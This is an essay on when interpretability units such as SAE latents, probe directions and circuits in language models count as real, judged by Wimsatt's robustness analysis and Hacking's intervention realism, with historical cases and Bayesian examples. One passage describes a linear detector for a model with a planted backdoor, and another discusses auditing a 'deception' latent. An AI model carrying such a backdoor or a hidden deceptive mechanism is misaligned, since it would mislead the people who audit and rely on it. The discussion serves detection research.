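# Robustness analysis and intervention-based realism as tests for interpretability units

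## What interpretability units are, and what it would mean for one to be real

Robustness analysis and intervention-based realism are two answers from philosophers of science to the question of when to believe in something nobody can observe directly, such as an electron or a gene. William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, proposed in 1981 that a thing counts as real when several independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving it agree. Ian Hacking proposed in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) that an entity should count as real once people can use it to affect and investigate something else. Wimsatt's "robustness" is unrelated to the more common machine-learning sense of the word, in which a robust model keeps working on adversarial inputs (inputs designed to fool it).

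The question has come up again for artificial neural networks. Engineers write the procedure that trains a network, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it, and nobody labels them. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from those numbers how a network produces its behaviour. Electrons cannot be seen, but a researcher with access to a model can print every number in it. She would still not know which groupings of those numbers are parts of the network's mechanism and which are only groupings.

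### Activations, directions, features and circuits

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token. Every layer updates this vector by adding to it. The vector at a given layer and position is called an *activation*. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the activation at any layer as the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier blocks have added. This running total is called the residual stream. Some of the blocks (attention heads) carry information from one token's position to another, and others (multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs) transform it in place.

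An activation with *d* numbers is a point in a *d*-dimensional space. A *direction* is a vector v in the same space, with length 1 for convenience. The dot product v·h, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, measures how far an activation h lies along v. For example, if h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then v·h = (0.6 × 3) + (0.8 × 1) = 2.6. The same calculation applies to real models, which have far more dimensions.

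Researchers tried to interpret single neurons before they turned to directions, and found that many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more properties than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. Another reason to look beyond single entries of the residual stream vector is that no operation in the residual stream favours the coordinate axes over other directions. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, partly because neurons with mixed responses can arise even when the properties do not outnumber the neurons.

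A *feature* is a property that a network supposedly represents internally, usually as a direction in its activation space. Papers define the word differently. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure whose activity both predicts a concept and causally affects it, so a structure does not qualify until an intervention has worked. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, calls any subspace of the activation space a feature and leaves its meaning to be determined by later evidence. Others call whatever their extraction method returns a feature. "The model has a feature for bridges" can therefore be a strong claim or almost no claim, depending on the paper's definition.

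*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that explaining a network by its features also involves a philosophical commitment, because it treats the features as representations. A representation is an internal component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and thereby drive suitable behaviour.

A *circuit* is a subgraph of a network's computational graph that carries out a particular computation. Its nodes are heads, MLPs or features, and its edges are the flow of information between them. The best-known example continues repeated sequences. Given the text A B C A B, a first attention head adds to each position information about the preceding token, so the position of C now contains information about B. A second head, at the final B, uses this information to attend to C and raises the probability that C comes next. In a small model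 with two layers and no MLPs, these two kinds of head are enough to produce the behaviour. The explanation is more complicated for larger models.

### How researchers find and test them

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a labelled property from activations. To test whether a layer carries information about grammatical tense, for example, a researcher collects its activations for many sentences of known tense and trains a probe on them. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property consists of one direction and a threshold. If the probe succeeds, the information can be decoded from the activations, though the probe may be using something that merely correlates with the label, and a flexible enough probe can learn patterns in noise. A common check is to train a second probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

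Probing requires someone to think of the property first. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild an activation x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, where fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ·x + cᵢ).

Each entry *i* is a *latent*. Its encoder vector eᵢ and offset cᵢ determine when and how strongly it fires, and its decoder vector dᵢ is the direction it contributes to the sum. Training adjusts all of these and the constant b to keep the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small, while a penalty on the total activity, weighted by a constant λ, keeps most latents at zero on any one token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such dictionaries, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents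 fired on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. The researchers chose the dictionary sizes and the penalty rather than deriving them from the model, which is one reason to distinguish latents from features. A latent is an entry in the SAE's dictionary, and whether it corresponds to a feature of the model is an open question.

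*Steering* changes the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the chosen direction and α sets the strength of the push, with a negative α pushing the opposite way. The direction may come from a probe's weights, an SAE's decoder, or the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Researchers also steer by fixing a latent at some value *c*. This is the same formula with v = dᵢ and α = c − fᵢ(h), so α varies with the input.

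*Ablation* removes a direction or a whole component from the model's computation. For a direction v of length 1, one replaces h with h′ = h − (v·h)v, which sets the reading along v to zero. For a whole component, one deletes its output. If the model then fails at some task, the removed part contributed to its performance on that task. If performance doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, since other parts may hold the same information.

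*Activation patching* replaces all or part of an activation with its value from a run on a different input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of running a model on "the capital of Italy is", saving an activation, and inserting it at the same place while the model processes "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that activation matters to the difference between the two prompts. The experiment can't show which activations matter to what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

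### Why existence is not the question

A space of two or more dimensions contains infinitely many directions, and it would contain the same ones if the network had never been trained. So existing in the network does not distinguish one direction from another.

Changing a reading is also trivial. Since v has length 1, v·(h + αv) = v·h + α, so adding αv always changes the reading along v by α. In the small example above, steering with α = 2 raises the reading from 2.6 to 4.6, and steering along a random direction would raise the reading along that direction by 2 as well. The effect on the model's output has to be determined by experiment.

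An intelligible label does little to narrow down which directions are real units, because arbitrary directions often look intelligible too. The simplest way to label a direction is to collect the inputs that score highest on it and look for a theme. Sharkey and colleagues report that this often yields plausible explanations for arbitrarily chosen directions. Automated versions, in which a language model writes the description and the description is scored on how well it predicts when the unit fires, have a similar weakness. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which such scores were high even for random structure.

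The front left third of a car engine exists, and one can measure its temperature, heat it, or saw it off and stop the car. One can do the same to a piston, but a mechanic would call only the piston a part. The dispute over features is about what the piston has that the front left third lacks.

Nobody has a list of the parts that a neural network's computation divides into. The obvious candidates are the components engineers built in: neurons, attention heads and layers. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that none of these divides the computation cleanly, since neurons and heads respond to mixtures of things and some representations may spread across several layers. They add that the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition of a feature, so nobody can say how many features there are. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) notes that researchers have described their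 dictionaries as orders of magnitude short of a "complete" set of features without saying precisely what would make a set complete.

A reasonable deflationary reply is that a confused concept can still be useful, and that engineering can proceed without settling whether the units are real. This seems right for some purposes, depending on how much one needs to claim about the unit.

### Three claims about one latent

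Latent 31,164,353 in the largest of the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries is known as the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Saying that it stands for the bridge could mean at least three things.

The weakest claim is the *direction claim*, that one can read the direction or move it to some effect. The evidence for it is good. Templeton and colleagues found that essentially all of the latent's strongest activations were on references to the bridge. They also had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about a thousand activations against the proposed meaning, and it judged the strong ones highly consistent with it. The latent responds to pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text, and according to Anthropic it also fires on discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's public demonstration, turning up the latent made the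 model mention the bridge in its replies to most questions.

For detection, the direction claim can be enough. Barez and colleagues describe a linear detector for a model with a planted backdoor, a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger sets off. The detector's direction came from contrasting prompts that contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour, yet it separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly (an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance). Its designers suggested that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many different directions would have separated them. This explanation should make a realist cautious, because the detector's success does not single out a part of the model.

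The *use claim* is that the model relies on the direction in ordinary operation. For example, it implies that when someone asks what colour the Golden Gate Bridge is, with no steering, the answer depends on this latent's direction. The previous two paragraphs don't settle whether it does, because an activation can contain information that no later layer uses, and strong steering may change the output by a route that the model never takes at normal strengths. A better test would ablate the direction while the model answers everyday questions, and check that answers about the Golden Gate Bridge get worse while answers about the Sydney Harbour Bridge do not. Under the definition of a representation given earlier, "the model represents the bridge here" must mean at least the use claim, since a component that carries information but has no effect on the output meets only half of that definition.

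The *unit claim* is that the latent is one part with stable boundaries. The bridge latent's boundaries are hard to locate, because its weaker activations include similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of critical notes on the paper, objects that the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the latent is active, and that naming latents after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security. Both descriptions can be true if weak activations greatly outnumber strong ones, which seems likely. The one-million-latent dictionary, trained on the same layer of the same model, has a latent for popular tourist attractions that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel. The model may have a part for this bridge, a part for famous landmarks that the larger dictionary's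 bridge latent only partly captures, or neither.

A direction can satisfy the use claim but fail the unit claim. For example, a model might have one part for San Francisco and another for suspension bridges, and an SAE trained to keep few latents active might merge them into a single entry because they often occur together. That entry would fire on the Golden Gate Bridge. Steering along it would produce talk of the bridge, and ablating it would damage ordinary answers about the bridge, because it overlaps with two things the model does rely on. But the merged entry would be a result of how the SAE was trained, not a unit of the model. Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction about refusal, the tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests: inducing refusal by changing an activation shows that the change has that effect under the conditions tested, but leaves open whether anyone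 has found *the* refusal mechanism.

This matters most when someone wants to conclude that something is absent from a model or has been removed. An auditor who deletes a "deception" latent and declares the model honest is assuming that the latent corresponds exactly to the model's own mechanism for deception, if it has one. If the latent covers only some of that mechanism, the rest is still in the model.

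## Robustness analysis: when agreement between methods is evidence

Scientists have long put more trust in a result that they can reach in several ways, but philosophers rarely studied this practice itself. Wimsatt (1981) did so in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*. He took the word "robust" from the population biologist Richard Levins, who proposed in 1966 that when every model of a system contains false simplifications, scientists should study the same problem with several models that simplify it differently and trust what the models agree on. He also took from the psychologist Donald Campbell the idea that several imperfect tests of an attitude or a personality trait can support one another when no perfect test exists.

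### Wimsatt's four steps

Robustness analysis, as Wimsatt sets it out, has four steps:

1. Gather several independent ways of deriving, identifying or measuring something.
2. Look for whatever stays the same across their results.
3. Find out how far the agreement extends and what it depends on.
4. Explain the cases in which it fails.

Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* retells the history of Brownian motion, which contains all four steps. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed that pollen grains suspended in water kept moving. He and later experimenters changed the particles, the liquid, the container and the lighting (step 1). The motion persisted (step 2), but it varied with the size of the particles and the temperature of the liquid (step 3). Einstein's molecular theory of 1905 explained both facts (step 4). If unseen molecules are knocking the particles about,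 small particles should move more than large ones, and particles should move more in a hot liquid than in a cold one.

The last two steps are easy to neglect because agreement seems sufficient, but a scratch on the microscope's lens would also show up with every particle, in every liquid and under every lamp. Unlike the scratch, the motion changes when conditions that should affect it change.

Wimsatt applies robustness analysis to more than experiments, including theorems that follow from different axioms and results that follow from different models. He groups these together because they all help distinguish what is real from what is an artefact, and they all fail in the same way, when methods assumed to be independent are not. Robustness analysis is useful whether this kind of agreement defines reality or is only evidence of it.

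### Boundaries that coincide

Wimsatt also uses agreement between methods to pick out objects. A table's edge is in roughly the same place whether one looks or feels for it, and several properties change together there. Illusions usually lack this agreement. For example, a stick half in water looks bent but feels straight.

A piston also passes the test, because the part that moves as one is also the part made from one piece of metal and the part a mechanic can lift out whole. The front left third of the engine has no boundary apart from the one its definition gives it.

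The boundaries need not be visible or tangible. Campbell proposed in 1958 that social scientists use the same criterion to decide whether a collection of people forms a group. Wimsatt's example is Martha McClintock's 1971 study of 135 women in college dormitories. In his account, the women's menstrual cycles were randomly timed at first, but after several months they had synchronized within 17 groups, which were also the sets of women who spent the most time together. One could therefore identify a woman's group from either her cycle or a chart of her social contacts.

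Later research undermined this example. Zhengwei Yang and Jeffrey Schank reported in 2006 that the cycles of 186 women living in Chinese dormitories did not synchronise, and that the synchrony in McClintock's data was no greater than chance would produce. Chance can produce convincing synchrony. If one woman has a 28-day cycle and her roommate has a 30-day cycle, the gap between their start dates shifts by two days each cycle, so the dates come together and drift apart about every fourteen months even if neither woman's cycle affects the other's. Coinciding boundaries are evidence for an object only if they coincide more closely than unrelated boundaries would.

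Wimsatt warns of two further mistakes. One is to credit a thing with very clear boundaries, such as a gene or a neuron, with what a larger system does. The other arises when a system as a whole has clear boundaries but different ways of dividing it give quite different parts. Neural networks could easily be like this. Everyone might agree that a network does addition even though no two methods agree on which parts do it.

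### Why several routes are safer than one

Wimsatt borrows two formulas from reliability engineering. Suppose that each step of an argument has probability p of containing an error, and that errors in different steps are independent. An argument with m steps, all of which have to be right, then succeeds with probability

(1 − p)^m.

If each step of an argument independently has a probability p = 0.05 of failing, a ten-step argument succeeds with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60, and a twenty-step argument with probability about 0.36. An argument that depends on every step can therefore be much less reliable than its weakest step.

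Now suppose there are m independent routes to the same conclusion, that each fails with probability p, and that one sound route is enough. All of them fail with probability

p^m.

Three separate ten-step arguments like the one above each fail with probability 0.40, but the probability that all three fail is only about 0.065. Wimsatt concludes that people who make mistakes should prefer many short, separate arguments to one long deduction from a few axioms, even though the axioms are more elegant.

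The second formula assumes that the arguments are independent. If the three arguments share their first step, the chance that all three fail rises from 6.5% to about 9.8%. More importantly, adding more arguments that share this step can't bring that chance below 5%, because an error in the step would make them all fail.

### The argument from coincidence

Hacking gives the best-known case of two independent routes in *Microscopes*, a chapter of *Representing and Intervening*. A low-powered electron microscope shows small dots in blood platelets, which biologists call dense bodies. Richard Skaer, who was teaching Hacking laboratory work, expected to prove that the dots were artefacts of the microscope.

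The test used slices of platelet mounted on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square. After photographing the slices in the electron microscope, the experimenter stained those with the most distinctive patterns of dots and photographed them again in a fluorescence microscope. The letters showed where to find the same part of the cell in both pictures. The dots were in the same places, and within five minutes of looking at the pictures Skaer knew that he had been wrong.

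A transmission electron microscope forms an image from electrons that pass through the specimen, while a fluorescence microscope forms one from light that the stained specimen gives off. Hacking calls these two processes "essentially unrelated chunks of physics" and thinks it would be a preposterous coincidence if both produced the same arrangement of dots when the cell contained no such dots.

Much of the strength of this evidence comes from the detail of the pattern. Two faulty instruments could easily agree by luck on a yes-or-no question. But suppose an artefact scatters five dots at random over twenty possible places. There are 15,504 ways to do this, so a second, unrelated artefact would match the first about once in 15,000 tries. Agreement on a precise number is similarly strong evidence. Schupbach mentions the physicist Jean Perrin's case for atoms, which rested on thirteen different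 ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance.

Hacking points out that nobody had to know what dense bodies were before running the test. This is a strength, because the conclusion does not depend on a theory of platelets. But the test shows only that something is there, and biochemists would have to find out what. Using different microscopes also guards against faults in the microscopes but not in the specimen. Both pictures came from the same slice, so a lump produced by the slicing would have appeared in both.

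Hacking adds a second argument about the grids. Their makers draw a large lettered grid in ink, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result. The letters they drew can then be seen through a dozen kinds of microscope. Because we know beforehand what the microscopes should show, the grids test their accuracy, which agreement alone cannot do. Hacking still says that agreement gives excellent but not conclusive reason for belief. For example, dark patches on a hot road can look like puddles from several angles and turn out to be a mirage.

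### Convergent and discriminant validity

Campbell and his fellow psychologist Donald Fiske had faced the same problem in 1959 with personality tests, where nobody can make a grid with a known answer. They asked for *convergent validity*, which means that different methods of measuring one trait agree. They also asked for *discriminant validity*, which means that measurements of different traits do not agree too much, even when they come from the same method.

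Suppose a psychologist measures sociability and diligence, each with a questionnaire and with ratings by colleagues. If the two sociability scores correlate at 0.6, the methods converge. But a correlation of 0.7 between the sociability and diligence questionnaires would signal a problem, because both may be measuring how favourably people like to describe themselves. Checking only for convergence would not have revealed this if the colleagues' ratings also favoured likeable people.

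Wimsatt treats convergent validity as a form of robustness. He treats discriminant validity, the second requirement, as a check that the methods agree because they respond to the thing in question. This check catches artifacts that appear whatever is being measured, such as a scratch on a lens. Wimsatt reports Campbell and Fiske's finding that very few of the properties social scientists had proposed did well on both requirements.

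### What three agreements are worth

Wimsatt's formula p^m gives the chance, before any results are in, that every method fails. A researcher with three agreeing results instead wants to know how likely it is that what the methods detected is real. That also depends on how likely it was to be real before the tests.

Suppose a researcher starts with a 0.2 probability that a candidate unit is real. Each of her methods detects the unit with probability 0.8 if it is real and 0.2 if it is not. Her starting odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. If the methods are independent, each detection multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. One detection raises the odds to 1 to 1 (a probability of 0.5), two raise them to 4 to 1 (0.8), and three raise them to 16 to 1 (about 0.94).

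If the unit is unreal, the chance that all three methods detect it anyway is 0.2³, or 0.8%. After three detections, there is still about a 6% chance that the unit is unreal. This figure is higher because she doubted the unit at the start, and it would be higher still for a more sceptical researcher.

Now let the methods share a weakness. If the unit is not real, then with probability 0.15 some artefact triggers all three at once. Keep each method's overall false-positive rate at 0.2, as before. Since the artefact accounts for 0.15 of this, each method must misfire on its own with probability q in the remaining cases, where

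0.15 + 0.85q = 0.2, so q ≈ 0.059.

If the unit is not real, the probability of three detections is now 0.15 + 0.85q³, or about 0.1502, up from 0.008. If the unit is real, it is still 0.8³ = 0.512. Three detections therefore multiply the odds that the unit is real by 0.512/0.1502, or about 3.4. The probability that it is real becomes about 0.46, which is lower than the 0.5 that a single detection gives.

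Much smaller artefacts also do damage:

| Probability of the shared artefact, if the unit is not real | Belief after three detections |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0.15 | 0.46 |

Each method's error rates are the same in every row. The rows differ in how the methods' errors are correlated, so a researcher who validated her methods one at a time could not distinguish the first row from the last.

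If the three methods were exact copies, the second and third would add nothing and belief would stay at 0.5. In the example, belief falls below 0.5 because at least one of the three methods would probably have missed a real unit, whereas the artefact triggers all of them every time. Agreement among all three is therefore slightly more typical of the artefact. If the researcher keeps adding methods with the same weakness, her belief is below its starting value of 0.2 from the ninth agreement onwards.

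### What independence requires

Stegenga and Menon (2017) argue in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that *ontic independence* between methods is not enough. Methods are independent in this sense when they are built from different materials and on different theories. This is the obvious way to make methods independent, and Hacking's unrelated chunks of physics are an example.

Their counterexample is a murder inquiry in which half the suspects come from La Jolla. The killer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood; among the others, both figures are 40%. Each clue on its own therefore raises the probability that the killer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or 33%.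 The hair and blood tests share no equipment or doubtful theory, but together they still mislead anyone who simply counts clues.

Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived. Its purpose is to show what independence has to mean if agreement is to be sure of helping. Their answer is *conditional probabilistic independence*. Two pieces of evidence E₁ and E₂ have it, relative to a hypothesis H, when each supports H by itself and

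P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H),

P(E₁ and E₂ | not H) = P(E₁ | not H) × P(E₂ | not H).

This means that once we know whether H is true, learning one result doesn't help predict the other. The strengths of the two pieces of evidence then multiply, as in the researcher's first calculation. If the clues in the murder case had met these conditions, they would have raised the probability to 69%.

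The definition allows methods to share some assumptions. Two microscopes may both depend on wave optics, and Stegenga and Menon see no problem with that, because nobody seriously doubts wave optics. A shared assumption is more dangerous the more likely it is to be false. Stegenga and Menon also concede that the conditions are hard to check, since a scientist would have to know how the methods' results are correlated both when her hypothesis is true and when it is false.

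Schupbach thinks that definitions of this kind miss what scientists are doing. Suppose that Brownian motion comes from a vital force in living matter, not from molecules. Then seeing one kind of pollen move makes it more likely that the next kind will move, so the two results are not independent if the molecular hypothesis is false. Yet it was sensible for Brown to try different pollens, because this ruled out his first idea, that the motion was peculiar to the large cylindrical grains he started with.

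On Schupbach's account, a new method adds the right kind of variety if it can rule out a rival explanation of the results so far. We should expect the method to yield a detection if the favoured hypothesis is true, and no detection if the rival is true. Brown used other pollens to rule out the explanation that the first grains were peculiar, and powdered minerals to rule out a vital force. His experiments were nearly identical except for the difference needed to rule out each rival.

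Schupbach also derives how much such a test is worth. In the simplest case the rival H′ excludes H, the new result eliminates H′, and every other hypothesis fits the result as well as H does. Then

new belief in H = old belief in H / (1 − old belief in H′).

If belief in H was 0.3 and belief in H′ was 0.5, eliminating H′ raises belief in H to 0.6. If belief in H′ was only 0.05, eliminating it raises belief in H to just 0.32. It is therefore most useful to test the most plausible rival, and even a clever experiment adds little support for H if it eliminates an explanation that nobody believed. The calculation is more complicated when a rival could be true together with H, though Schupbach argues that eliminating such a rival normally supports H as well.

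The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute suggests. In the example above, "the unit is not real" covers two situations, one with the artefact and one without. The methods are independent within each situation but dependent when the situations are combined. A researcher who has separated the situations can ask which method would distinguish them. Suppose she has three detections and a belief of 0.46. If a fourth method with the same weakness agrees, her belief falls to 0.41. If the fourth method instead has the same error rates but false positives unrelated to the artefact, its agreement raises her belief to 0.77. She may multiply her odds by this method's likelihood ratio because of conditional independence, and Schupbach's account explains why she should have looked for such a method.

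A weakness of his account is that the researcher has to think of the rival explanation first. A method that differs from the others in many ways may rule out explanations nobody has thought of, which is a good reason to value crude variety even when nobody suspects a particular artefact.

### Twelve models with the same mistakes

Wimsatt's own example of failure comes from evolutionary biology. Group selection is natural selection between groups of organisms, which could favour a trait that helps the group even if it harms the individual. By the 1970s most leading theorists thought that it hardly ever mattered, and a series of mathematical models supported this view. The models came from different biologists, some of them sympathetic to group selection, and made mostly different simplifications, so their agreement looked like the kind that Levins had recommended.

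Michael Wade then tested group selection on laboratory populations of flour beetles and found that it could overwhelm individual selection working in the opposite direction. He went back to twelve of the models and found five assumptions that many of them shared. Each model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made them all. The assumptions were all biologically unrealistic, and each by itself made group selection look weaker than it is.

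One of the models' assumptions was, in effect, that new groups draw their members from a single well-mixed population. New groups would then start out much alike, leaving almost no variation between them for selection to act on. Another was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they produce new groups, although differences in reproductive rate have a far larger effect on selection.

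Wimsatt calls this kind of agreement *pseudo-robustness*, when methods seem independent but share a source of error. He doubts that so many modellers made the same mistakes by accident. He suggests that the assumptions looked harmless to them because they were used to thinking of a group as a mere collection of individuals. The example shows that having different people do the work gives little protection against shared error, even when they want different answers. An experiment with beetles, which did not depend on the assumptions, exposed the error.

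Biologists still argue about how much group selection matters in nature, but the agreement between the twelve models would be poor evidence for their conclusion even if it turned out to be right.

### The mesosome

In the 1950s and 1960s electron microscopists saw a bag-shaped membrane structure inside certain bacteria. Philip Fitz-James named it the mesosome in 1960. According to Stegenga and Menon, he had preserved ("fixed") the cells with several chemical techniques, seen the structure in both electron and light microscopes, and claimed to have seen it in living bacteria with a special stain. Others found mesosomes in more species, and biochemists purified them and tried to work out their function. Biologists now regard the mesosome as an artefact of the way microscopists prepared the cells.

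Nanninga, in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'*, recalls helping to discredit the mesosome. Around 1967 he began to study the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* by freezing and fracturing the cells without fixing them first. He eventually concluded that the cells contained no mesosomes, though mesosomes appeared when he fixed cells with osmium tetroxide before freezing them. Conference audiences reacted with disbelief and sometimes open hostility. Mesosomes had fit what people expected to find. A well-known model at the time had the cell's DNA attached to the cell membrane, and *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, a colleague's memoir, describes mesosomes as often touching the region that holds the DNA.

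Stegenga and Menon diagnose a bottleneck, since the various observations all relied on a common technique for preparing the specimens, which changing the microscope did not alter. The dense-body test was open to the same kind of error, but here the error occurred. Fitz-James's stained living cells fit the diagnosis less well, since they had not been fixed. Perhaps anything that disturbs the membrane can produce such structures. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont of the Asian Citrus Psyllid* describes them as frequent in *Bacillus subtilis* grown with a compound that damages it, and as inconspicuous in untreated cells. If that is right, the structures are evidence of membrane damage even though no such organelle exists.

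Philosophers have disagreed about what the episode means for robustness. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that it is a test that robustness fails. According to Culp's *Defending Robustness* (1994), his case is that microscopists spent fifteen years treating a variety of preparation techniques as support for the mesosome before they decided that the techniques had produced it, and that they did not use robustness to choose between conflicting observations. Culp replies that a fuller reading of the research shows that the more robust body of data ended up against the mesosome, and that microscopists rightly used this as their reason for calling it an artefact.

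In *Mesosomes*, Hudson (1999) rejects both her history and the importance she gives to robustness. He thinks the microbiologists used what he calls reliable process reasoning, in which one first establishes that a procedure is reliable and then believes its results. On this view, one good technique can outweigh several poor ones that agree.

Rasmussen is right that a count of techniques would have misled people for years, and Culp may well be right that the count eventually changed, but the count does not seem to have made the difference. Nanninga's comparison is close to what Schupbach describes. If mesosomes are organelles, unfixed cells should contain them. If fixation produces them, they should appear only in cells fixed before freezing. The fixed cells also served as a control, because they showed that mesosomes were visible with this technique when present.

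Hudson's point still holds. A defender of the mesosome could have replied that freezing destroys a delicate organelle and fixing protects it, which would produce exactly the same results. Rejecting that reply requires some reason to think that freezing disturbs a cell less than osmium does, and counting how many methods agree can't provide one. Robustness arguments therefore seem to require at least some knowledge of how the individual methods work.

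A conclusion can be true even when all the evidence for it passes through a bottleneck. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty offered six kinds of evidence that DNA is the substance that can turn one type of bacterium into another. All six came from analysing the same purified extract. According to Stegenga and Menon, critics replied that the extract could contain up to 5% undetectable protein, which might be causing the change. Avery and his colleagues were right, but the objection still applied to most of their evidence. The extract's chemical composition, ultraviolet absorption, electrical movement and molecular weight all depend mostly on its main component, so a trace of protein would hardly affect them.

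A more informative test used an enzyme that breaks down DNA. The enzyme stopped the extract from working, which would be surprising if a stray protein was responsible. Critics replied that nucleic acid might have been covering an active protein, but this was a harder case to make. So methods that share a bottleneck can differ a good deal in value, depending on whether they test the rival explanation that the bottleneck leaves open.

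### When methods disagree

Methods often disagree, and a failure to detect something does not automatically count against it. Some techniques, for example, fail to show Hacking's dense bodies. How strongly a miss counts against a unit depends on how likely the method was to detect it if it were real. Suppose the researcher in the earlier example has a belief of 0.8 that a unit is real after two independent detections. If a third method with the same error rates finds nothing, her belief drops to 0.5. If the third method would have detected a real unit only 30% of the time, and an unreal one 2% of the time, her belief drops only to 0.74. Before counting a miss as evidence against the unit, she should test whether the method can detect a unit of the same kind that she already knows is present.

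A miss by one method can raise belief more than a third detection would. In the earlier case, a shared artefact triggers all three methods whenever it occurs. Three detections left belief at 0.46, but two detections and a miss bring it to about 0.92. The miss shows that the artefact did not occur this time, and without the artefact two false positives in a row are very unlikely. The 0.92 figure depends on the strong assumption that the artefact always triggers all three methods. But more generally, if one common fault could explain a set of agreeing results, a result that the fault could not have produced is stronger evidence than another agreement.

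For the remaining cases, Wimsatt reasons that if two methods are examining the same thing, whatever is true of it is true under both. When their results conflict, either the methods are examining different things or the difference comes from how the thing interacts with each instrument. In the second case, researchers can use the conflict to learn about the instruments' biases and then revise their estimate of the thing.

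Photographs of Mars and its moon Deimos illustrate this. Engineers cleaned up the pictures by adding many of them together, which cancelled random noise and strengthened whatever stayed in the same place. Deimos moves, so the process removed it along with the noise, and anyone who relied on the processed pictures alone would have concluded that it didn't exist. People who knew it was there could recover it by adjusting the processing, for example by tracking its orbit.

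A practical way to investigate a disagreement is therefore to vary its suspected cause and keep everything else the same, as Nanninga did when he fixed some of his cells and left others unfixed. Taking a majority vote is much worse, since several of the methods may not be independent. Wimsatt adds that how much we can learn from a mismatch is directly proportional to what we already know. The people looking for Deimos, for example, knew its orbit. Someone with two conflicting methods and no independent knowledge of either can conclude that at least one is misleading or that they measure different things, but can't tell which.

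## Whether interpretability methods agree on the same units

Interpretability researchers have many methods for picking out a direction in a network, but most of them have a lot in common. If two methods would fail in the same cases, their agreement is weak evidence that they have found a real unit. The table lists what each method depends on and what it shares with the others.

| Method | What it depends on | What it shares |
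|---|---|---|
| SAEs with different seeds | Each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list | Everything except the random starting weights |
| SAEs of different designs or sizes | The same, with another way of enforcing sparsity or another length of list | Linearity, sparsity, the activations and usually the text |
| Probes | One direction is enough to read the property, and the labels are right | Linearity and the activations, but not sparsity |
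| Differences of means | The two sets of prompts differ, on average, only in the property | Linearity, the activations and often a probe's prompts |
| Analysis of weights | A component's weight matrices show which directions it reads and writes | Linearity, but no activations or text until someone labels the result |
| Ablation and patching | The rest of the model processes the altered activation normally | The prompts, and often a direction that another method supplied |

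Many of these methods also share a final step, automatic labelling. If the same language model labels two directions, a bias in that model could make the labels more similar than the directions are.

### Which pairs could count as independent

Retraining an SAE with a new seed tests whether a latent was an accident of the starting weights, but does not test for errors caused by the sparsity penalty. If that penalty led one SAE to merge San Francisco and suspension bridges, as in the earlier example, it would favor the same merger in every run, so the merged latent could well reappear with every seed.

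A probe and an SAE make a better pair because a probe has no sparsity penalty. They still use the same activations and look for a single direction, and the same text can mislead both. Joshi and colleagues give the example that if sentiment and topic always change together in the available texts, nobody can tell from those texts whether the model represents them separately. A probe and a difference of means that use the same prompts are closer to one method than two.

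Weight analysis is the best method to combine with an SAE when the concern is that a latent reflects a peculiar sample of text. If the latent's decoder direction matches one that a later attention head reads strongly, the sample is an unlikely explanation, because the head's direction can be found from the weights alone. Both methods still describe the model in terms of directions, so the match would not show that directions are the right kind of unit.

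Ablation and patching intervene on the model, and Joshi and colleagues separate such methods from those that find associations, such as SAEs and automatic labels. An intervention can support the claim that the model uses a unit when an association cannot. But researchers often ablate a direction that an SAE or a probe has already identified. The ablation then tests the direction's effect and does not identify it independently.

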